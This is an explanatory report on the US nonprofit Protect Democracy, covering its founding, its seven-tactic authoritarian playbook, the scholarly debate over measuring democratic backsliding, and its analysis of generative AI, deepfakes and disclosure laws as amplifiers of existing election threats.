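# Protect Democracy: its founding, its mission and how AI entered its work

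## The founding in 2017 and the idea of gradual democratic decline

Protect Democracy is an American nonprofit whose lawyers, policy staff and technologists work to keep the United States from sliding into authoritarian rule. Former lawyers from President Barack Obama's White House launched it in February 2017, a month after Donald Trump first took office. The group sues government bodies and officials, lobbies for legislation, publishes research and builds software for election officials. Since 2023 it has also dealt with artificial intelligence, which it first treated as something that could worsen existing threats to elections. It now has a programme on AI tools and policy called the AI for Democracy Action Lab.

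### Decline without a coup

Protect Democracy grew out of a worry about democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of a democracy's institutions, usually by elected leaders. These leaders keep most of the outward forms of democracy, including courts and elections, but increasingly use the government's powers to shield their friends and harass their critics. This is harder to notice than a coup, in which soldiers openly seize power. *Trench Lawfare* (Ball, 2020), a profile of the group for TIME, quotes the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky as saying that backsliding happens "imperceptibly to many citizens". Justin Florence, one of the group's founders, gave Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Venezuela as examples when he spoke to Reid (2023) in *Interview with Justin Florence (Protect Democracy)*.

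This makes backsliding hard to identify while it is happening. Officials can usually defend each step on its own, so an organisation that waits for unmistakable evidence may wait too long, but one that treats every step as part of a pattern may mistake rough politics for backsliding. Political scientists also still debate what the term means and how to measure it, as the California Law Review article *Lawyers in Backsliding Democracy* acknowledges.

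### The founders and the launch

Ian Bassin was an associate White House counsel under Obama from 2009 to 2011, and Florence worked in the same office. By the time Trump took office, both had left government, Bassin for international antipoverty work and Florence for a large law firm. They consulted scholars who study authoritarianism abroad, including Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who wrote *How Democracies Die*. According to Ball, they half hoped to hear that they were out of their minds, but the scholars shared their fears. "No one rolled their eyes," Bassin told her. The scholars' response was a reason to take the worry seriously, though people who have spent their careers studying failing democracies are also the most likely to believe that another is failing.

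Accounts differ on when Protect Democracy was founded. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ian Bassin*, a biography of him as a winner of its fellowship, gives 2016, while the group's own profile on the Hispanic National Bar Association's careers site gives early 2017. Both dates fit Florence's recollection. He told Reid that the founders began discussing the project in November 2016, and they announced it the following February.

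Sources also disagree on the number of founders. Ball counted two, but Florence named a third, Emily Loeb, another former Obama White House lawyer, as part of those first conversations. Tax filings compiled on ProPublica's *Protect Democracy Project* page support his account, so three is the better count. They list Loeb as unpaid secretary and treasurer from the first filing, for the year to June 2017, through the filing for 2020. Loeb joined the Justice Department under President Joe Biden in January 2021, and later accounts of the group mostly feature the other two founders.

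The founders launched the group under the name United to Protect Democracy. TheLawyerMag's *Top Obama lawyers to track Trump administration's ethics* described the name as a nod to a line in Obama's farewell address. The official transcript of the *Farewell Address* (2017) does not contain the phrase. Its closest wording is a call on citizens to be "guardians of our democracy", so the name may echo the theme of the speech.

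The Hill's *Obama lawyers team up to fight Trump*, drawing on a report in Politico, reported that Protect Democracy had a $1.5 million operating budget and a staff of five, which it expected to double soon. The staff had already filed 50 Freedom of Information Act requests for federal records on ethics in the new administration. Bassin told Politico that democracy often declines over years, through many smaller steps, though people expect it to end in "a singular thunderclap". Sean Spicer, then the White House press secretary, answered that the administration had raised ethics training and oversight to a new level.

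The founders set up two legal bodies from the start, as American advocacy groups commonly do. Protect Democracy Project is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the charity may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits. It does research, public education, technology and litigation. The second body is a "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely but cannot offer donors the deduction. It handles the lobbying of Congress and state legislatures. It kept the launch name for years, as an older version of Protect Democracy's *About Us* shows, and is now called Protect Democracy United. "Protect Democracy" refers to the two together.

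### A norm that is not a law

One of Bassin's jobs in the White House had been to advise officials on rules kept in binders that each administration since Eisenhower's had handed to the next. Many of these rules had no basis in statute. Ball describes one, a 14-page memo from Jimmy Carter's presidency that sets out when and how White House staff may contact the Justice Department. It is meant to keep politics, and the appearance of politics, out of decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute.

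In February 2017 Reince Priebus, Trump's chief of staff, contacted the FBI, part of the Justice Department, because he wanted it to publicly rebut a New York Times report about contacts between Trump associates and Russian agents. The White House openly acknowledged that Priebus had contacted the bureau.

Bassin saw this as an early and telling sign, and it illustrates what the founders thought they could contribute. A rule of this kind works only because officials expect one another to follow it. If a chief of staff ignores it, there may be no offence to charge and no obvious plaintiff to sue, and a citizen who has never heard of the memo sees only a phone call about a newspaper story. Former White House lawyers know the memo exists, so they can point out the breach, ask for the records, and press Congress to turn the custom into law. The founders' argument was about what happens when such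 breaches accumulate and nobody objects. One call does not show that a democracy is in decline, since a new and inexperienced staff could make the same mistake once.

### Mission and methods

Protect Democracy's original statement of purpose focused on the presidency. Law&Crime's *Fmr Obama Lawyers Band Together With New Group to Fight Trump* reported at the time that the group pledged to monitor, investigate and litigate against "any action taken by the Executive Branch" that could erode the public's ability to hold leaders to account. The group's current mission statement, on its *About Us* page, is broader: "to prevent our democracy from declining into a more authoritarian form of government."

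Litigation is Protect Democracy's most visible method. The group now counts more than 100 lawsuits, and some early ones used mundane statutes in inventive ways. When Trump created a commission to look into supposed mass voter fraud, the group and its allies sued under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which sets procedures such a commission must follow. The group also told states they did not have to hand over the voter data the commission wanted, and the commission closed within months.

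Bassin combines methods because the authoritarian governments he studied, on both the left and the right, used litigation, voting restrictions, policy and public messaging all at once, and he argues that their opponents have to work as broadly (*Ian Bassin*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). The group's lawyers, lobbyists, press staff and programmers share projects. Its staff have also organised open letters by former Justice Department officials, including one with about 2,500 signatures that protested against Attorney General William Barr's effort to seek a lighter sentence for Trump's associate Roger Stone. Barr publicly distanced himself from the president while the group was preparing that letter. The group takes this as a sign that Barr felt pressure from within the department, but the timing alone cannot establish that the letter was the cause.

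### From one president to the system

Florence told Reid that the founders expected to run Protect Democracy for four or eight years, until Trump left office, and then close it. Their model was Freedom to Marry, which shut down after the Supreme Court recognised same-sex marriage. They changed their minds after talking to Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, who wrote *How Democracies Die*, and to other experts. They came to believe that Trump was a symptom of weaknesses that had built up under presidents of both parties, as Congress ceded powers to the executive, and that one election could not fix them.

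The group first expanded into elections in 2018, when it intervened in Georgia and Florida, where candidates for high office were overseeing the elections in which they were running. According to Ball, its lawsuit in Georgia helped prompt Brian Kemp, the Republican candidate for governor, to resign as secretary of state, the official in charge of the state's elections. A year later the group convened a task force of about 50 experts to plan for election crises. The task force singled out the old law on how Congress counts the electoral votes for president, because its loose wording could be exploited. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol during that count on January 6, 2021, and in December 2022 Biden signed the Electoral Count Reform Act. Florence says the act included all of the group's major priorities, and also credits the many legislators and scholars who worked on it.

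The group worked with the Republican senator Mike Lee on a bill to limit the president's emergency powers, which a Senate committee approved by 11 votes to 2. It also sued on behalf of El Paso County, Texas, to challenge Trump's use of an emergency declaration to pay for a border wall, and a federal judge ruled against the administration in 2019. Ball listed the case among the group's big wins, but it became moot when the Biden administration changed the policy, so it resolved less than it had seemed to in 2020.

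The group's decision to look beyond one president has some outside support. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) argued that American democracy's decline in many states had sped up even while Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. But Trump's return to office in 2025 brought the group back to the concerns of 2017. *Deceive, Disrupt, Deny in full effect* (Allen, 2026), an update to the group's report on that year's midterm elections, warned that "the president's election interference strategy" had accelerated over the previous four months.

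### Size and money

By June 2020 the group had 66 employees, who worked from home across the country. Florence put the staff at almost 100 in 2023, and the group now reports more than 100. Its donors in 2020 included foundations and individuals such as Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Seth Klarman, a Boston investor who had been the largest Republican donor in New England before Trump. The Packard Foundation also lists the group among its grantees.

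The filings that ProPublica compiles cover the charity alone, without its lobbying arm.

| Period | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2017 | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 2018 | $7.0 million | $3.9 million | $6.3 million |
| 2020 | $27.4 million | $12.2 million | $27.9 million |
| 2022 | $32.9 million | $18.1 million | $59.3 million |
| 2024 | $55.5 million | $34.4 million | $93.1 million |

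Contributions made up 94 per cent of the 2024 revenue. Income held steady at $33 million to $34 million a year from 2021 to 2023, when Trump was out of office, so donors also treated the work as unfinished. The reserves at the end of 2024 would have covered more than two and a half years of spending at that year's rate.

### The charge of partisanship

Critics have called the group partisan since its first week. The Washington Free Beacon covered the launch from a conservative viewpoint under the headline *Obama Lawyers Unite to Launch Legal Attacks Against Trump Administration*. Some Republican lawyers objected to how soon Obama's former officials had turned on his successor. One, George Terwilliger, a senior Justice Department official under George H.W. Bush, called it "really bad form" in a Reuters report carried by Fortune, *Obama Administration Lawyers Are Moving Swiftly to Join the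 Fight Against Trump* (Toh, 2017). InfluenceWatch, a site critical of left-leaning advocacy groups, describes Protect Democracy as a "left-of-center litigation organization" that exists to oppose Trump's policies. It points to a suit alleging that the 2016 Trump campaign conspired with Russia and WikiLeaks, which a federal court in Virginia dismissed.

Ball, a more sympathetic observer, wrote in 2020 that most of the early hires were liberals and that the group had struggled to build a public identity that "transcends its liberal roots". She added that even conservatives who distrusted Trump had wanted to give the new president time to grow into the job.

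Protect Democracy replies in *Protecting Democracy Is Not Partisan* that it is nonpartisan but "not always bipartisan". It does not work for or against any party's candidates, but it will not look for a Democratic offender each time it acts against a Republican one. It borrows three tests from political science: a democratic party accepts defeat, rejects violence, and breaks with extremists in its own ranks who do neither. The group judges that a powerful faction of the Republican Party has failed all three, though many individual Republicans pass.

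The group cites its staff and allies as evidence of good faith. By 2020 its employees included a former Republican campaign operative who had consulted for the Koch brothers' political organisation, and a former Republican Senate aide who had written for the conservative *Weekly Standard*. That March it assembled 37 former Republican members of Congress and officials for a Supreme Court brief arguing that Trump's accountants had to comply with a subpoena. Stuart Gerson, who ran the Justice Department's Civil Division under the first President Bush, worked on the border wall case. These examples rebut the claim that only Democrats support the group, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it exists to oppose Trump, since conservatives can oppose him too.

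Protect Democracy's conduct towards Democrats is better evidence of whether it is nonpartisan. It raised the same objection against Jim Hood, the Democratic attorney general of Mississippi, as it had against Kemp in Georgia, because Hood appeared to be using his office to help his own campaign for governor. It pressed for limits on emergency powers under both Trump and Biden, and filed a brief on the subject in the Supreme Court case over Biden's cancellation of student debt. These examples don't establish how often it opposes each party. The group says most of the danger now comes from one side, so most of its targets will too. A sceptic will accept that imbalance only if the group can define authoritarian conduct without reference to party. Its answer is a list of seven tactics, which Bassin traces to the founders' first consultations with experts on authoritarian leaders abroad (Center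 for Ballot Freedom, 2025, *Podcast with Ian Bassin*).

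## The authoritarian playbook and its seven tactics

The seven tactics come from Protect Democracy's *The Authoritarian Playbook* (2022), a 28-page guide for journalists. The group produced it after reporters asked for practical advice on covering threats to American democracy, according to Sullivan's Washington Post column *Press' new beat* (2022). Jennifer Dresden, a political scientist, was the lead author. The guide draws on published scholarship and case studies of Hungary, Russia, Venezuela, the Philippines, India and other countries.

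The group argues that leaders who want to escape democratic limits tend to use the same tactics:

- Politicizing independent institutions means bringing bodies that should stand apart from party politics, such as courts, prosecutors and election offices, under a faction's control. By December 2021 partisans were trying to do this to election oversight in at least seven American states.
- Spreading disinformation means pushing falsehoods deliberately and persistently. The group's main example is the claim that Trump really won the 2020 election, which more than a third of Americans believed.
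- Aggrandizing executive power means weakening the legislature and courts or filling them with allies. Trump, for instance, ignored congressional subpoenas.
- Quashing dissent means silencing critics in the press, the opposition, civil society or the government itself. In Hungary, allies of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán bought up most of the independent media.
- Scapegoating vulnerable communities means turning a majority against a minority for political gain, as parties in Hungary and Poland did when they demonised immigrants and claimed to speak for the "real" nation. The group also calls this tactic "targeting".
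- Corrupting elections means continuing to hold them while tilting the rules, suppressing votes or overturning results. Trump, his advisers and some state and local officials tried to block certification of the 2020 result.
- Stoking violence means encouraging politically useful violence or looking away from it. Some political leaders refused to condemn the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

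Aaron Baird, the group's director of policy communications, told reporters at a training session that the tactics "interact and they build on each other", according to the National Press Foundation's *7 Tactics Authoritarians Use and What Journalists Can Do* (2022). The aftermath of the 2020 election is the clearest American example. Trump's false claim of victory gave supporters a grievance, and some of them stormed the Capitol. Politicians then used the same claim as a pretext for rewriting election laws. By the group's count, at least 19 states passed changes that made voting harder and gave partisans more chances to interfere with counting and certification. Violence can also keep opposition voters at home and give a government an excuse to restrict protest. The group describes these links but doesn't measure them, and some of the 19 states might have changed their laws even without Trump's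 claim.

### The argument for looking for a pattern

The reasoning behind the guide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Modern authoritarians mostly advance in small steps.
2. Each step, seen alone, can look like ordinary politics.
3. The steps follow similar patterns in different countries.
4. Reporters who know the pattern can therefore separate real danger from partisan noise.

There is good evidence that coups have become less important. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that takeovers by elected leaders accounted for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90 per cent more recently. Little and Meng accept the latter figure in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, even though they doubt that democracy is in global decline. But elected leaders can also move fast. Good Authority's *US democracy is under attack* says that backsliding usually takes several years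 but is now happening in the United States at "breakneck speed". A tool for spotting small steps matters less when the steps are large, though people may still disagree about what those steps mean.

When Protect Democracy launched the guide, Steven Levitsky, one of the scholars the founders had consulted, said that many modern attacks on democracy resemble ordinary politics because they "take forms that are legal or constitutional". The Carnegie Endowment makes the related point that democracy's defenders have institutions and habits of mind suited to obvious threats such as violent takeovers.

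One reason the steps recur across borders is that leaders copy one another. *Learning to Backslide* (Zuborova and Becker, 2026) points to Hungarian methods that reappeared in Poland and to Russia's "foreign agent" laws, which spread to Georgia and Serbia. However, the guide's foreign cases are mostly countries where democracy had already weakened, so they can't by themselves show how much warning a tactic gives. That would also require counting the leaders who used the tactic in countries where democracy held up. The group itself says that all politicians engage in spin, so a single lie is weak evidence of authoritarianism.

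Some evidence suggests that knowing the pattern helps. Review of Democracy's *The Weakness of the Authoritarian Playbook* (2025) draws on interviews with activists and politicians who had resisted such tactics. Polish groups had watched Hungary, and Israeli groups had watched both Hungary and Poland, so they were alarmed immediately and could describe the threat credibly to others. But because the interviewees were already involved, their recollections cannot establish that the comparison persuaded anyone who was undecided.

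### Presidential power as a hard case

The guide advises reporters to judge an event by how far it departs from modern precedent, how frequent and intense such events are, and whether it puts the whole system at risk. A flowchart from Protect Democracy adds more specific questions about whether the act concentrates power, whether the leader is acting alone, how allies are reacting, whether other institutions are pushing back, and whether the same person has used other tactics from the list.

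The group calls the growth of presidential power a "puzzle". Presidents of both parties have expanded the office for decades, so expansion alone cannot identify an authoritarian. Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge the Supreme Court from nine members to 15 after it blocked his New Deal laws. Ronald Reagan's administration evaded congressional restrictions on support for Nicaraguan rebels in the Iran-Contra affair. Both were serious breaches, but members of Roosevelt's own party rejected his plan, and Congress quickly defended its authority against Reagan's officials.

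The group judges that Trump's first term went further because he combined many methods. He relied on emergency powers, pardons and acting appointments, disregarded Congress's spending decisions and claimed immunity from the courts. Support from allies also matters. Baird saw the many Republican members of Congress who voted against certifying the 2020 election as a greater risk than Trump's own efforts to overturn it.

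These questions sort the cases plausibly, but the reactions of allies and courts can be seen only after the event, which is a problem for a method meant to give early warning. The questions would also have made Roosevelt's plan look more dangerous if his party had supported it. That makes sense when measuring risk to the system, but less when judging the leader, since parties support their presidents on ordinary matters too. Protect Democracy accepts that it has "no simple bright-line answer or mechanical test".

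### The risk of selective judgement

Without such a test, people may find the pattern in their opponents and excuse it in their friends. The guide's treatment of vulnerable communities is open to this objection. Its examples of using state power against minorities include decisions in Trump's first term to limit consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements, and to roll back a fair-housing rule. It also cites an exemption for certain lenders from a law on disclosing mortgage data. A conservative could defend all three as ordinary policy. The group concedes that ideological differences can be hard to separate from scapegoating.

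Baird answered the charge of bias by saying that "it's not biased to say a duck is a duck". He also warned reporters against treating every political fight as an emergency, because false alarms would make the public less sensitive to real ones. The guide, as quoted by the Bucks County Beacon, recommends that the press be "unbiased, but not neutral". It says reporters should apply one standard to everyone and report the result without presenting it as a dispute between two equal sides. Its longer advice, which Protect Democracy intends for coverage of any president, includes avoiding uncritical reporting of events staged to glorify the office.

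Reporters may apply the standard unevenly, but finding more fault with one party does not prove that they have. The same is true of the group's own choice of targets. One check would be to ask people with different politics to rate the same acts with the names and parties removed. Even fair judgements may not persuade readers. Michael Bugeja, who recommended the guide in an article for Poynter (2023), wondered who would believe reporters' answers in a country where many people hate the other party more than they love their own.

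### The debate over measuring backsliding

A broader challenge concerns the worldwide decline of democracy that the guide takes as its background. Much of the evidence for that decline comes from experts' ratings. V-Dem, a large academic project, asks specialists to answer questions, such as whether an election was free and fair, on a five-point scale. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, has its analysts agree on scores.

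Andrew Little and Anne Meng objected in 2024 that experts might have applied harsher standards as news coverage of backsliding grew. They cited Polity, another dataset, in which the United States' score fell from 10 to 8 after Trump's election in 2016, below its score in the era of racial segregation. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Somalia's.

Little and Meng looked at indicators that take little judgement to measure. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares had fallen slightly. Leaders were not evading term limits more often. Of the 234 who reached the end of their permitted time in office between 2000 and 2018, 60 tried to stay and 34 succeeded. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being murdered. Overall, these indicators showed little sign of a global decline in democracy.

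Little and Meng considered the objection that leaders have switched to subtler methods, which would fit the playbook, but found it insufficient. If leaders were getting better at tilting elections, they should be winning more of them.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defended V-Dem, the project they work on. They argued that election results miss much of what an elected leader can damage, including courts, civil liberties and the press. V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions about countries they know well, and its statistical model gives less weight to raters whose answers diverge from the others'. The decline was also easier to see over ten years. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries got clearly worse on V-Dem's electoral index and 11 got clearly better.

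They found no evidence that pessimism had distorted the scores, but acknowledged that their model would probably miss a shift that affected all of a country's experts together. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found that more engaged experts on American democracy were no more pessimistic than others. Little and Meng replied in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, where they welcomed these checks but said that none directly tested for the gradual, shared change in standards they had proposed. They also granted that their own indicators were incomplete.

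The disagreement challenges Protect Democracy's claim, repeated in *Authoritarianism, explained* (2024), that the global threat is rising more than it challenges the playbook. Little and Meng accept that backsliding has occurred in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and declining countries could share a method even if the world average is flat. Their question about elections remains open. They raise the possibility that leaders do attack democratic institutions but voters punish them for it, in which case the tactics could be common and still often fail.

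### Authoritarian Action Watch

In its current tracker, Authoritarian Action Watch, Protect Democracy makes its own expert judgements of how quickly the use and effectiveness of each tactic are changing in the United States. It rates the change on a seven-level scale from improving to worsening. The ratings moved sharply between Protect Democracy's July 2026 update and the late November version of its *Threat Tracker*, after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections.

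| Tactic | July 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stoking violence | Escalating | Rapidly escalating (6) |
| Targeting vulnerable communities | Rapidly escalating | Rapidly escalating (6) |
| Aggrandizing executive power | Rapidly escalating | Escalating (5) |
| Politicizing independent institutions | Rapidly escalating | Escalating (5) |
| Quashing dissent | Rapidly escalating | Escalating (5) |
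| Corrupting elections | Rapidly escalating | Improving (3) |
| Spreading disinformation | Rapidly escalating | Improving (3) |

The overall rating in November was 3, "Improving", even though five of the seven tactics were still escalating. A simple average would have been 4.7, so the group evidently gave some developments more weight than others. It supports each score with a recent event. For executive power it cited reported White House plans to work around the new Congress, and for dissent, the attorney general's refusal to rule out investigating lawmakers who had promised to scrutinise the administration.

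The scores measure the direction of change, so a country in serious trouble can still be "improving". Protect Democracy's older *Authoritarian Threat Index* instead rated the level of threat from 2017 onwards and allowed comparisons with other countries. On that index, 3.3 counted as a "Severe Threat".

The November rating for disinformation is debatable. The group reasoned that losing candidates had largely conceded, and it counted Trump among those who accepted defeat. Yet its entry on elections quotes a November 9 post in which Trump asked whether anybody really believed the election was honest, and blamed voting machines and "dumps" of early votes. Other raters could reasonably have treated the post as disinformation and scored that tactic higher.

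### Disinformation and doubt

Trump's post gave several reasons to distrust the result but no alternative count. It fits the group's view that the goal of disinformation is sometimes "to undermine the notion that anything in particular is true" rather than to make people believe a particular lie.

The guide describes two uses of disinformation. Leaders can use it as a weapon to damage opponents and give supporters a false grievance, which works only if people believe the false claims. They can also use it as a smokescreen to avoid accountability, which only requires people to be confused. Someone who thinks every source lies has no reason to act on an accurate report of corruption, so the leader benefits even if that person distrusts the leader too. This doubt also lets a dishonest politician dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage called the liar's dividend.

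Corrections work better against false beliefs than against general distrust, because a distrustful reader may see a correction as just one more claim. They can also backfire, because people tend to believe what they have heard repeatedly. The guide warns of this "illusory truth effect" and tells reporters to keep false claims out of headlines. It also advises them to investigate who pays for and spreads the lies, and to explain how officials run and check elections, which gives readers something they can verify for themselves.

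Intent is harder to establish than effect. A leader who puts out contradictory stories may want to confuse people or may be careless. The group acknowledges that authoritarians are sometimes "opportunistic, myopic, or even bumbling".

### Why AI did not need an eighth tactic

The guide's contents list, its account of the seven tactics and its one-page reference for reporters do not mention AI or deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings or images of things a person never said or did. The guide came out five months before ChatGPT made generative AI widely familiar. By August 2024 Protect Democracy was already working on AI, but its restatement of the playbook kept the same seven tactics and still left AI out.

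The list could cover AI because it classifies what leaders do to voters, critics and institutions, whatever tools they use. A false story is disinformation whether it spreads through state television, paid accounts or a synthetic recording. A government that used AI to identify and punish its critics would be quashing dissent, and one that used it to bypass officials who might refuse an order would be aggrandizing executive power.

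The drawback of this flexibility is that placing AI under an existing tactic does not show whether AI makes the tactic slightly cheaper or far more effective. That takes evidence about each use. The playbook is also about politicians who seek to gain or keep power. A prankster or a foreign government can use AI to mislead voters too, and in those cases asking how the culprit's allies in Congress are reacting will not help a reporter judge the harm.

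## Generative AI as an amplifier of election threats

A year before the 2024 presidential election, Protect Democracy argued in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) that generative AI would escalate existing threats but was "unlikely to introduce qualitatively new threats". The group called AI a "threat amplifier", but limited the claim to the near term, writing that AI "currently remains" one. It wanted people to take AI seriously without losing sight of larger dangers to the election.

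### The argument of November 2023

Since the 2020 election, AI models had improved so much that people often could not tell their output from human work, and far more people could use them. A company that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT can set rules for its users and watch for abuse. But anyone can download an open model such as Meta's Llama 2 and modify it, including to get round its safeguards.

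The group named five weaknesses that AI could exploit:

- Online audiences had scattered across many platforms, some of which had laid off safety staff. Short videos, which are harder to analyse than text or still images, were increasingly dominant.
- Election offices were short of money and facing threats. Public records requests had already overwhelmed some of them and fed baseless allegations of fraud, and AI could produce such requests in far greater numbers.
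- A small number of persuadable voters in a few states can decide a national election. Robocalls had already targeted marginalised communities to keep them from voting, and a deepfake of a trusted local leader's voice could make such calls more convincing.
- Voters increasingly distrusted what they saw and heard, which made the liar's dividend larger.
- Russia, Iran and China had strong reasons to interfere, because American policy on Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan seemed to depend on who won.

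Once voters know that convincing deepfakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss a true recording as fake without anyone having to make a deepfake. This is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a large crowd at a Detroit airport. Protect Democracy expected AI to make voters doubt sound and images too, which they had been less likely to question than text.

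Warnings about deepfakes can add to the same doubt. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of evidence on AI and elections from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, cautions that alarmist talk about AI could reduce trust in democracy. Protect Democracy therefore had a practical as well as an intellectual reason not to overstate the threat.

It also warned against concentrating on what it called the "fake October surprise", a convincing deepfake released in the last days of a campaign to change votes. The group thought AI would do more damage by expanding methods that already worked, such as suppressing votes, harassing officials and disrupting the count. Its examples included false records of vote tallies, doctored footage from ballot drop boxes and robocalls with the wrong polling instructions. Many of these are attempts to stop people voting or to discredit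 the result, and some would come after Election Day. Election officials who planned mainly for one late video would be unprepared for them.

### The shredded ballots in Kentucky

The group illustrated the argument with a false claim on Twitter about shredded Republican ballots in Kentucky's election for governor. The group dated the election to 2018, but it took place in November 2019, when the Democrat Andy Beshear narrowly beat the Republican governor, Matt Bevin. According to a report reproduced in Capitol Fax's *Get ready for 2020 shenanigans, campers* (2019), a user wrote at 8:39 p.m. of having "just shredded a box of Republican mail in ballots" and added "Bye bye Bevin".

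State officials said there was no evidence for the tweet's claim, according to ProPublica's *Misinformation Efforts Over Kentucky Vote Could Be Playbook for 2020*. Twitter closed the account that posted it but refused to remove screenshots of the tweet, which it said did not break its rules. The screenshots went viral. Gideon Blocq, whose company tracks misinformation, watched thousands of automated accounts spread the story while Bevin was alleging unspecified "irregularities".

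Protect Democracy judged that the tweet had limited impact, and asked whether a realistic picture would have given it more. It compared an image from an early 2021 model with a far better one from late 2023, and said both took only minutes to make with free tools. A picture might well have persuaded more people, but the tweet spread widely as plain text, and Blocq thought it worked better because it matched what the losing candidate was saying. AI would have improved the fake, but it would not have supplied the bots, the platform's leniency or the governor's complaints.

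### Advice to AI companies

In March 2024 Protect Democracy published its first public recommendations for technology companies, written by Nicole Schneidman, who had led a Facebook team that worked on products for community groups. *The Shortlist* (Schneidman, 2024) made four recommendations each for social media, messaging and generative AI companies. In the group's *This is much bigger than deplatforming*, she explained that she kept the list short because at Facebook she had received more outside advice than she had the resources to follow.

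Schneidman described the task as risk management. She thought companies could never judge every post, so they should set limits in advance. One was a cap on how many messages or invitations an account could send in a given period, which would slow heavy senders regardless of what they said. The notes to the online version of her report cite Facebook, where 0.3 per cent of users sent 30 per cent of the invitations behind the rapid growth of the original "Stop the Steal" group.

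Protect Democracy first recommended that generative AI companies have election teams fully in place at least six months before the vote and keep them until Inauguration Day. It published this advice on March 11, which left companies about eight weeks to put the teams in place. It also asked companies to direct users to official voting information and to train models to refuse election questions they could not answer reliably.

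Another recommendation was that AI companies explicitly forbid customers from using AI to spread falsehoods about voting procedures or to intimidate voters and election officials. The ban would also cover businesses that build products on the companies' models. Many companies had only general rules against "harmful" or "misleading" uses, which left it unclear whether they covered voter suppression.

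Finally, the group asked companies to mark synthetic images, video and audio with both a visible label and a hidden signal. The label tells viewers that AI made or altered something, but a dishonest user can often remove it. Social media companies could still identify a file with a cropped-out label by checking for a hidden signal, such as an invisible watermark or signed metadata (information about a file's origin that software can verify). Voters can't see the hidden signal, so without a label they would depend on a platform to check for it and tell them. Neither kind of marking helps much against someone who uses an open model and turns the marking off, and the group said that no single method would be enough.

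### Wisconsin's disclosure law

The group favoured disclosure in legislation too. Ten days after it published the advice, Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, signed Assembly Bill 664, which requires labels on political advertisements that contain AI-generated audio or video. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) gives the terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Audio or video "substantially produced in whole or in part" by generative AI |
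| Audio advertisements | The words "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end |
| Video advertisements | A readable label throughout each synthetic portion, stating whether AI generated the video, the audio or both |
| Penalty | Up to $1,000 for each intentional violation |
| Broadcasters and hosts | No liability unless they are a committee responsible for the advertisement |

The state's Ethics Commission enforces the law. Protect Democracy's website says the law took effect in November 2024, but the legislature's lawyers give the date as March 23, 2024 in *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Used in Political Advertising* (Hurley, 2024).

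The group supported the bill, but the public record doesn't show that it played a large part in its passage. Legislators from both parties introduced the bill on November 9, 2023. According to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *Legislative Efforts* page, Protect Democracy United registered in favour on December 4, the second of ten organisations to register an interest. It reported four hours of work on the bill, all in the second half of 2024, after the bill became law. The Wisconsin Broadcasters Association reported 26 hours. These filings cover only lobbying, so the group may have helped in other ways.

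In *Three reasons Wisconsin's approach to AI is a model for other states*, Protect Democracy praised the bill's bipartisan support and its focus on audio and video, which voters are used to trusting. It also argued that disclosure is legally safer than prohibition. The First Amendment strongly protects political speech, and a ban requires a court to accept that the state may suppress some of it, while a label lets the speech continue.

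*Kohls v. Bonta*, a later California case, supports that argument with a qualification. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a state law that had barred people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election deepfakes in the months around a vote. The plaintiff had parodied a Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice. The law allowed labeled parody, but the judge had found in 2024 that the required lettering would fill the whole screen. A disclosure rule can therefore also fail if the label overwhelms the speech, though Wisconsin requires only a label that people can read.

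Wisconsin's law is easier to defend partly because it does less. It would not have covered the Kentucky tweet, which was plain text, and its $1,000 fine is small for a well-funded campaign. It also requires the same label on a fabricated confession as on an AI translation of a candidate's own speech, so voters can't tell from the label which one is deceptive. Most state laws on political deepfakes likewise require disclosure without limiting use, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026).

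### What happened in 2024

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall imitating President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Less than three months earlier, the group had imagined a robocall in a trusted leader's voice. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician said the audio took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in June 2025.

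The call fits the idea of AI as an amplifier because it used a cheap AI-generated voice for an old method of voter suppression. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that AI had added much. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they pointed out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, that rules against such calls already existed, and that the call could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally. Protect Democracy's version, with a local leader's voice, would have been more plausible as a personal call.

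Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world, compiled by the magazine WIRED. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, in which misleading content about the American election used simple edits and other "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI.

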